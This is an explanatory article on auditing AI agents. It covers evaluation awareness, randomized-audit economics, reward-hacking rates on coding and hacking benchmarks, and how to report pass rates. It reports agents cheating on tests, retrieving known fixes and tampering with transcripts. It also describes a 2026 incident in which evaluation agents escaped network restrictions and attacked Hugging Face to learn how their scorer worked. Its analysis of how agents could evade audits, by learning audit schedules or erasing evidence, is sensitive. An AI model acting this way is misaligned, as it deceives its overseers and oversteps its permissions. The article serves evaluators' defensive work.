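Evaluators often look for signs of recognition in what a model writes. *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, reports one such count by Apollo Research from the same o3 run. The share of alignment evaluations in which the model said it seemed to be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Such counts miss any recognition that the model doesn't mention. Højmark and colleagues recount that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the model never wrote about it.

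*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), a study from Anthropic, measured how hard it is to tell audits from real use. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, saw two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and had to pick out the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly, so it would be 50% if audits were indistinguishable from real use. Comparing pairs worked better than rating transcripts one at a time, because the judge sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

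Petri, the automated auditor that also took part in the blind saboteur audit, normally invents the system prompt, tools and code for each scenario. Kissane and colleagues gave it a library of real system prompts, tools and code to use instead. Over 50 audits for reward hacking, the average win rate, meaning the share of pairs in which the judge failed to identify the audit, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge still identified the audit in about two thirds of pairs.

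In each audit, the model under test (also Sonnet 4.5) was told to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. Its rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly as the audits became more realistic. Sonnet 4.5 may hack about as often whether or not a task looks like a test, in which case the old, unrealistic audits measured its hacking rate roughly correctly. Or even the improved audits may still have been too easy to recognise. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure which situation it is in. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked slightly more in the more realistic audits, but the error bars were large.

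The win rate doesn't show whether the model under test recognises the audit. The judge compares an audit with a real transcript, while the model sees only its own task and may miss clues that are obvious in a comparison. So the unchanged hack rate is mildly reassuring about Sonnet 4.5 on this kind of coding task, but it isn't evidence that recognition never matters.

Real tools and code don't make an implausible scenario convincing. In one scenario, the model learned that it would be shut down and could prevent it. The win rate was near zero even with real tools and code. Making the scenario more detailed and believable raised the rate to 15.0% without them and only 19.3% with them. For comparison, the researchers also paired real transcripts with each other, and the judge tended to mistake real conversations with harmful requests for tests. An audit of harmful requests should therefore be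 compared with real harmful requests, so that the judge can't identify it by its subject.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a theoretical paper, considers an overseer who hides from an AI whether a task is real or a test. A misaligned AI might then misbehave in a test and reveal itself, or it might behave well in real work in case it is a test. Both effects depend on the AI's uncertainty, so audits don't have to look perfectly real to be useful.

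### When rare random audits deter cheating

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse this kind of uncertainty with the economics of law enforcement. In the standard theory, people break a rule when they gain more from it than they expect to lose in penalties. A government can inspect rarely if its fines are high enough, but nobody can pay more than they own. The developer of an AI agent faces no such limit because it writes the agent's training objective. Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't learn beforehand which tasks the auditor will examine, and the developer can make the penalty as large as necessary.

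Here is an invented example. An honest attempt at a task earns an agent 0.4 points on average, because it often fails. Cheating earns 1 point unless an auditor detects it. The auditor examines 1% of tasks at random and detects 80% of the cheating in them, even when the agent tries to hide it. If a detected cheat loses 100 points, cheating earns on average

$$1 - 0.01 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 0.2,$$

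which is less than the 0.4 for honest work. If any one of the conditions fails, cheating pays much better than honesty:

| Situation | Average reward for cheating |
|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 0.2 |
| A detected cheat loses only the 1 point it earned | 0.992 |
| The agent can erase all the evidence at a cost of 0.1 points | 0.9 |
| The agent can find out which tasks the auditor will examine, at a cost of 0.1 points | 0.894 |

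If the agent can erase the evidence, neither a larger penalty nor more frequent audits would help, because the auditor never finds anything. If it can learn the audit schedule, it cheats on the 99% of tasks that it knows won't be audited and works honestly on the rest. Learning the schedule earns it an extra 0.6 points on every unaudited task, so doing so stops being worthwhile only when the auditor examines more than five tasks in six, whatever the penalty. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore especially vulnerable to such an agent.

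More auditing can also make the remaining cheating harder to find. Suppose an agent caught cheating on a task loses only the 1 point for that task, and it can give up 0.1 points to hide the evidence well enough to cut the auditor's detection rate from 80% to 30%. If the auditor examines 15% of tasks, hiding the evidence lowers the agent's expected loss by $0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.075$ points. That is less than the 0.1 points it would give up, so the agent doesn't hide the evidence, and the auditor catches $0.15 \times 0.8$, or 12%, of the cheating. If the auditor examines 30% of tasks, hiding saves 0.15 points and becomes worthwhile, and the auditor catches only $0.30 \times 0.3$, or 9%. Cheating still earns more points than honest work in both cases, but an evaluator who saw only the number of detected violations would conclude that doubling the audits had reduced cheating by a quarter.

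Developers may not be able to scale penalties without limit. The training method GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers. If the auditor detects one cheat in a group of eight and the other seven answers earn equal rewards, the detected cheat has an advantage of −2.47 whether the penalty is 10 points or 1,000. A developer who relies on rare, severe penalties would need a training method that preserves their size.

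A penalty imposed after training may have no effect. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one AI agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its profile told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. Gans and Holden similarly note that a nominal sanction need not change how an agent ranks its options.

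### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was supposed to exploit a particular software vulnerability and submit a secret string as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and about 700 of them joined the attack.

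Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They soon found an unauthorised way to produce the secret strings, but a published description of the benchmark led them to expect that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. The scorer did not check the transcripts for this. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and at least 20% of those in the investigators' dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

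The agents responded to the prospect of an audit largely by trying to defeat it. Gans and Holden attribute this to the failure of two of their three conditions. The agents expected to lose at most the credit for the task, and on an impossible task an honest agent had no credit to lose. Agents that thought they had already disqualified themselves had even less reason to stop. The scorer was also fixed in advance, which made it worth investigating. The remaining condition held, since evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it.

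This explanation covers only one incident and came afterwards, but it fits the details well, including the otherwise puzzling fact that agents kept attacking after they had the answers. It also suggests that even a rumour of a check can do harm when a model has no honest way to earn credit.

### Choosing when to audit and what to reveal

**Timing.** An evaluator should choose which work to audit after the model has finished it, whenever an audit at that point can still measure the same thing. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, show how much can go wrong otherwise. Take the coding model that works honestly on 98% of tasks it recognises as audited and 60% of the rest, and suppose an evaluator audits a random 20% of its work in a way that it can recognise. The audits suggest that it misbehaves on 2% of tasks. By their formula, this is too low by

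$$(1 - 0.20) \times (0.40 - 0.02) = 0.304,$$

so the true rate is 32.4%. Auditing half of the work would reduce the error to 19 points, but the confidence interval would also shrink around the wrong figure. In a simulation of an agent that always knew whether it faced an audit, Zhu and colleagues had it attempt a violation in 79.2% of episodes, and the audits gave an estimate of 0.0%.

Real models may exploit such signals much less. GPT-4.1 mini did so only after receiving a planted instruction to look for an audit notice, and even then the gap between unaudited and audited episodes was just 7.5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues didn't establish that any real model does this without such an instruction.

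An audit after the fact can't prevent harm. If the auditor has to approve actions before they take effect, it should make a new random draw for each action to decide whether to audit it, and respond in the same way and equally fast either way.

Auditors have to keep secret which work they will examine, but they can disclose the rules of the audit. In Gans and Holden's model, agents are deterred only because they know how likely an audit is and what the penalty for a violation would be. A developer can therefore tell an AI model that auditors examine a random share of its work and which conduct they penalise. Choosing at random among several different auditors after the AI model submits its work also makes studying any one of them less useful.

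A random sample of real work is the best material for auditing everyday behaviour because it needs no disguise. Rare or dangerous situations still require constructed scenarios. An evaluator can run a crude and a realistic version of the same scenario and compare the model's behaviour. A large difference is strong evidence that the model responds to the test itself, but finding no difference is weaker evidence that it doesn't, as with Sonnet 4.5, because the model might recognise both versions as tests.

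The auditor should read a record that the model can't alter. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents did 20 small coding tasks inside an isolated container, while the researchers logged every action from outside it. Agents that cheated nearly always acknowledged a conflict with their instructions in their written reasoning, and about one in three weighed the risk of detection. The outside record preserved the evidence whether or not they did. An evaluator who also keeps the model's local log can compare the two, and any discrepancy may point to tampering. But even a complete record can't expose a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test.

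Under the severe penalty in the invented example, cheating earns 0.2 points on average, which is less than the 0.4 for an honest attempt at an ordinary task but more than the zero for giving up on an impossible one. Giving an agent 0.3 points for stopping and reporting that it can't do the task makes stopping better than cheating. The credit has to stay below 0.4, or the agent would do better to give up on ordinary tasks too. Even then, the agent may give up on solvable tasks that are much harder than average, so a developer should mix in some tasks known to be impossible and some known to be solvable, and check that the model reports the right ones.

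Credit for owning up is harder to arrange once an agent has broken the rules. A light penalty for those who confess encourages disclosure but weakens the deterrent against the original violation, and Gans and Holden show that sometimes no single penalty can both encourage disclosure and deter the violation. They suggest a separate, larger penalty for continuing after the breach, which would give an agent that has already disqualified itself a reason to stop. This works only if the agent would have to give up enough to continue without leaving evidence.

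## Reporting a pass rate and reading other people's

People who read a published pass rate can rarely rerun the audit, so they depend on what the evaluator publishes with it. That should include at least:

- whether the developer trained or selected the model on this auditor's verdicts, or on those of a similar auditor
- the auditor's true-pass and false-pass rates, with the number of outputs behind them and the model that wrote those outputs
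- the result of an independent check on a random sample of the audited outputs, failures included
- the pass rate of a known-bad control
- how many outputs the auditor couldn't score, and whether the evaluator counted them as failures or left them out

The conditions of the test matter too. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a configuration, so the centre learned of the difference by reading other evaluators' transcripts.

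### An invented report

Everything in this example is invented. A developer has trained a coding model with a test suite as the reward, and the model now passes 97% of the time. The developer publishes this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trained on the auditor? | Yes, the test suite supplied the reward |
| Pass rate | 970 of 1,000 scored programs (97%) |
| Unscored | 12 further programs crashed the auditor |
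| Error rates before training | $s$ = 98% and $f$ = 4%, each measured on 200 programs by the starting model |
| Known-bad control | Passed 188 of 200 (94%) |
| Independent check of 200 random passes | 60 competent (30%, 95% interval about 24% to 36%) |
| Independent check of all 30 failures | 15 competent |

The developer checked passes and failures separately because a random sample of 230 programs would have contained only about seven failures. To combine the two results, weight each by the number of programs it represents:

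$$\frac{970 \times 0.30 + 15}{1000} = 0.306.$$

Estimated competence is therefore 30.6%, with an interval of about 24% to 37%, and not 97%.

Correcting the pass rate with the error rates from before training would give 98.9%, but the first line of the table is a warning against doing this. The control is more informative because a model that can't do the task passed almost as often as the trained one.

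The independent check also shows that the auditor now passes about 95% of competent programs (291 of 306) and 98% of incompetent ones (679 of 694), so its verdict is almost useless for telling them apart.

The 12 unscored programs could hardly change the estimate. It would rise to 31.4% if all of them were competent and fall to 30.2% if none were. With 200 unscored programs, the range would be 25.5% to 42.2%, and the developer would need to find out why the auditor kept crashing.

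The developer should next read the 140 false passes in the sample and group them by cause. Suppose 91 contain the expected outputs of the visible tests, 28 suppress an error message without fixing the fault behind it, and 21 have unrelated bugs. The developer should first repair the weakness that lets the 91 pass, perhaps by generating new test values at scoring time. If the repaired suite rejects every program of that kind and changes no other verdict, the pass rate will fall to about 53% while competence stays at 30.6%. That is an improvement, although the pass rate is still much too high.

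Rescoring the old programs shows only whether the repair catches a trick the developer has already read about. The next measurement needs fresh tasks, a new random sample for the independent check and another run of all the controls. If the developer retrains the model on the repaired suite, suppressed errors could well spread next, as a second empty answer did in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

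### Estimating the cheats that nobody found

Some careful evaluations lack a measured error rate, because it is hard to count what an auditor has missed. In late 2025, CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give these rates and label them lower bounds:

| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of logs with a solution due to cheating |
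|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for the specific tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server without using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes its auditor. Three language models read each transcript, along with the original score and the intended solution, and rated their confidence in any cheating from 1 to 10. The published figures count cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then confirmed every successful cheat, which should remove most false alarms but can't recover cheats the models missed. CAISI therefore describes the figures as what its tool detected rather than as a claim about how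 any model behaves.

The averages also hide differences between models. All the solutions counted in the 0.2% came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which cheated this way on five of 498 tasks, or about 1%. The table covers only successful cheating. Failed attempts were much more common, and every model in the Cybench logs had tried at least once to guess an answer.

One way to estimate the misses is to search twice, using different methods. METR had done this a few months earlier, as described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Its staff read runs with suspiciously high scores and had a language model flag suspicious transcripts. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed every flagged run. On one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both methods found the same two hacks. The language model alone found two more, and the search for high scores alone found one more.

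Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same calculation works here. The high-score search found three hacks and the language model four, with two in common, so the estimated total is

$$\frac{3 \times 4}{2} = 6,$$

one more than the five that METR found. Such small numbers make this very rough. It is probably also too low, because the formula assumes that the two methods miss hacks independently, whereas a subtle hack is likely to escape both. METR itself concluded that it might have significantly underestimated the amount of reward hacking.

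A rate can depend heavily on the tasks. METR found that o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, but in every run on one task from another set, RE-Bench. METR suggests the difference may arise because models could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench.

Cheating rates can also differ widely on the same benchmark. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 newer models on 23 of the Cybench puzzles. Without an instruction against cheating, the models cheated in 37.1% of their passes. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, and the comparable figure here is 15.4% (78 cheated passes in 506 runs).

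Kouremetis and colleagues gave their models dedicated web search tools and used only puzzles of medium difficulty. They also counted a pass as cheated if the transcript contained any sign of cheating, while CAISI required the cheating to have produced the solution. The fiftyfold difference between the two cheating rates therefore doesn't mean that CAISI missed nearly all the cheating in its logs. Because of such differences, a reader can't apply one evaluation's cheating rate to another, even on the same benchmark.

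Kouremetis and colleagues do well on several items in the list. They publish the pass rate (41.5%) beside a "solve rate" (26.1%), which counts only passes without signs of cheating. They also disclose that they left out one model's run under one prompt because the model ended 18 of 23 tasks within six messages. They do less well on the judge, which they didn't test independently beforehand. They found that it overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. In response, they added a search for suspicious commands and a human review.

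The solve rate is an imperfect measure of what the models can do. When Kouremetis and colleagues warned the models that cheating meant automatic failure, cheated passes fell from 78 to 11 and clean passes rose from 132 to 174. GPT-5.4 went from two clean passes to seven. Unless the warning only led the models to cheat less visibly, they could honestly solve some of the puzzles they had cheated on.

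### Retrieved fixes on SWE-bench Pro

The same distinction matters for a result from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. SWE-bench Pro consists of real software tasks that developers have already completed, so an agent can sometimes look up the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor was given the problem and the transcript but not whether the run had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web.

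Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 87.1%, so it derived a fix in only about 32% of runs ($0.871 \times 0.37$). Cursor then removed the repository's history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the benchmark again. The model's score dropped to 73.0%, whereas it should have dropped to about 32% if the model had retrieved only the fixes it couldn't write. Assuming that it still solved everything it had derived before and nothing it had failed, it could write about three quarters of the fixes it had looked up.

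If competence means deriving the fix, Opus 4.8 showed it in about 32% of the original runs, but in as many as 73% when it had no easier option. Someone choosing a model to work on new bugs would probably care more about the second figure.

The rerun is a good independent check on the 87.1%, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a cheat. It doesn't check the 63%, and Jain gives no error rates for the AI auditor. Part of the drop might also come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. A pass in the sealed environment can still be false. METR (2025) estimated that agent-written code that had passed all the human-written tests still needed an average of 26 minutes' work before a project could accept it.

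Leaks are especially harmful to comparisons. These are scores on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model | Ordinary environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Sealing the environment reduced Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from about 15 points to 6 and moved Composer 2.5 from ahead of Opus 4.6 to behind it. Composer had the largest drop in Cursor's study, 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says Cursor no longer treats Composer's ordinary score on that benchmark as reliable. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), which presents a corrected version of the benchmark from three Chinese institutions, reports a similar drop of 21.48 points for one of the highest-ranked models.

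A score that doesn't fall is weaker evidence. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro when Cursor sealed the environment. Yet ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that the company Datacurve audited runs of Opus 4.6 and found that the model had read the fix from the repository's history in more than 12% of them. Both findings can be right if the model mostly looked up fixes that it could have written. The two companies may also have used different prompts, and Jain notes that telling a model to keep working without stopping increased its attempts to cheat.

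Developers can notice this kind of problem during training by tracking other benchmarks. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run at the AI company Poolside in which the model's SWE-bench Pro score rose 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the jump, and found that the model could get the fixes from the repository's history.

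### A cheating rate of 0.8%

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. Its reward hacking rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates.

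A cheating rate is itself an auditor's verdict, so it needs the same information beside it as a pass rate. Two invented models show why:

| Invented model | Runs with cheating | Share of those the auditor catches | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Cheats in ways the auditor misses | 16% | 5% | 0.8% |

The confidence intervals, such as 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's reported rate of 4.1%, cover only sampling error.

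The evidence on these models fits either explanation. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score of 62.8% shows that the auditor catches some cheating, but it is weak evidence that the auditor would catch a different style. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, which makes undetected cheating more plausible. Among earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 cheated on 56.5% of the Cybench puzzles when nobody told it not to, and GPT-5.5 on 21.7%. On the other hand, Cursor found that GPT models' scores generally fell less than Opus 4.8's when it sealed the environment, and that comparison doesn't depend on spotting cheats. OpenAI may have made its newer models more honest.

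Asking the models wouldn't settle it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking puzzles, and all of them tried to cheat. CyberScoop reports that they didn't reliably admit it when asked and often left it out of their written reasoning. Several other tests would help more.

The most direct check is to measure the auditor's miss rate on known cheats. AISI did this for its own monitor, using examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, and still presents its results as lower bounds. Such examples are probably easier to catch than average, since a person has already noticed them. A tougher test would be to instruct the low-scoring model to cheat as subtly as it can and mix those transcripts with ordinary ones.

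Evaluators can also use tasks that nobody can pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* creates these by making a coding task's tests contradict its written instructions, so any pass is a sign of cheating and no one has to interpret a transcript. This method wouldn't detect a model that cheats only on solvable tasks, or one that behaves well because it recognises the test.

A third option is to close the loopholes and run the same tasks again, as Cursor did. If a model with a reported cheating rate of 0.8% then lost 15 points, the auditor almost certainly missed some cheating. If its score stayed the same, the model might still have taken shortcuts it didn't need.

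An independent reviewer could also read a random sample of the runs that the auditor cleared. If the reviewer can recognise cheating that the auditor can't, finding none in 300 runs would put the upper 95% limit on the share of cleared runs with cheating at about 1%. In the second invented model, about 15% of the cleared runs contain cheating, so a good reviewer would find about 46 cases in 300.

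Finally, developers can disclose whether they penalised the model in training whenever a similar monitor flagged it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that monitors used this way may stop catching later hacks. A low rate is stronger evidence of honesty if the developer never trained the model against anything like Gray Swan's auditor. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so direct training on them is unlikely, but a model could still have been trained against a different monitor with the same blind spots.
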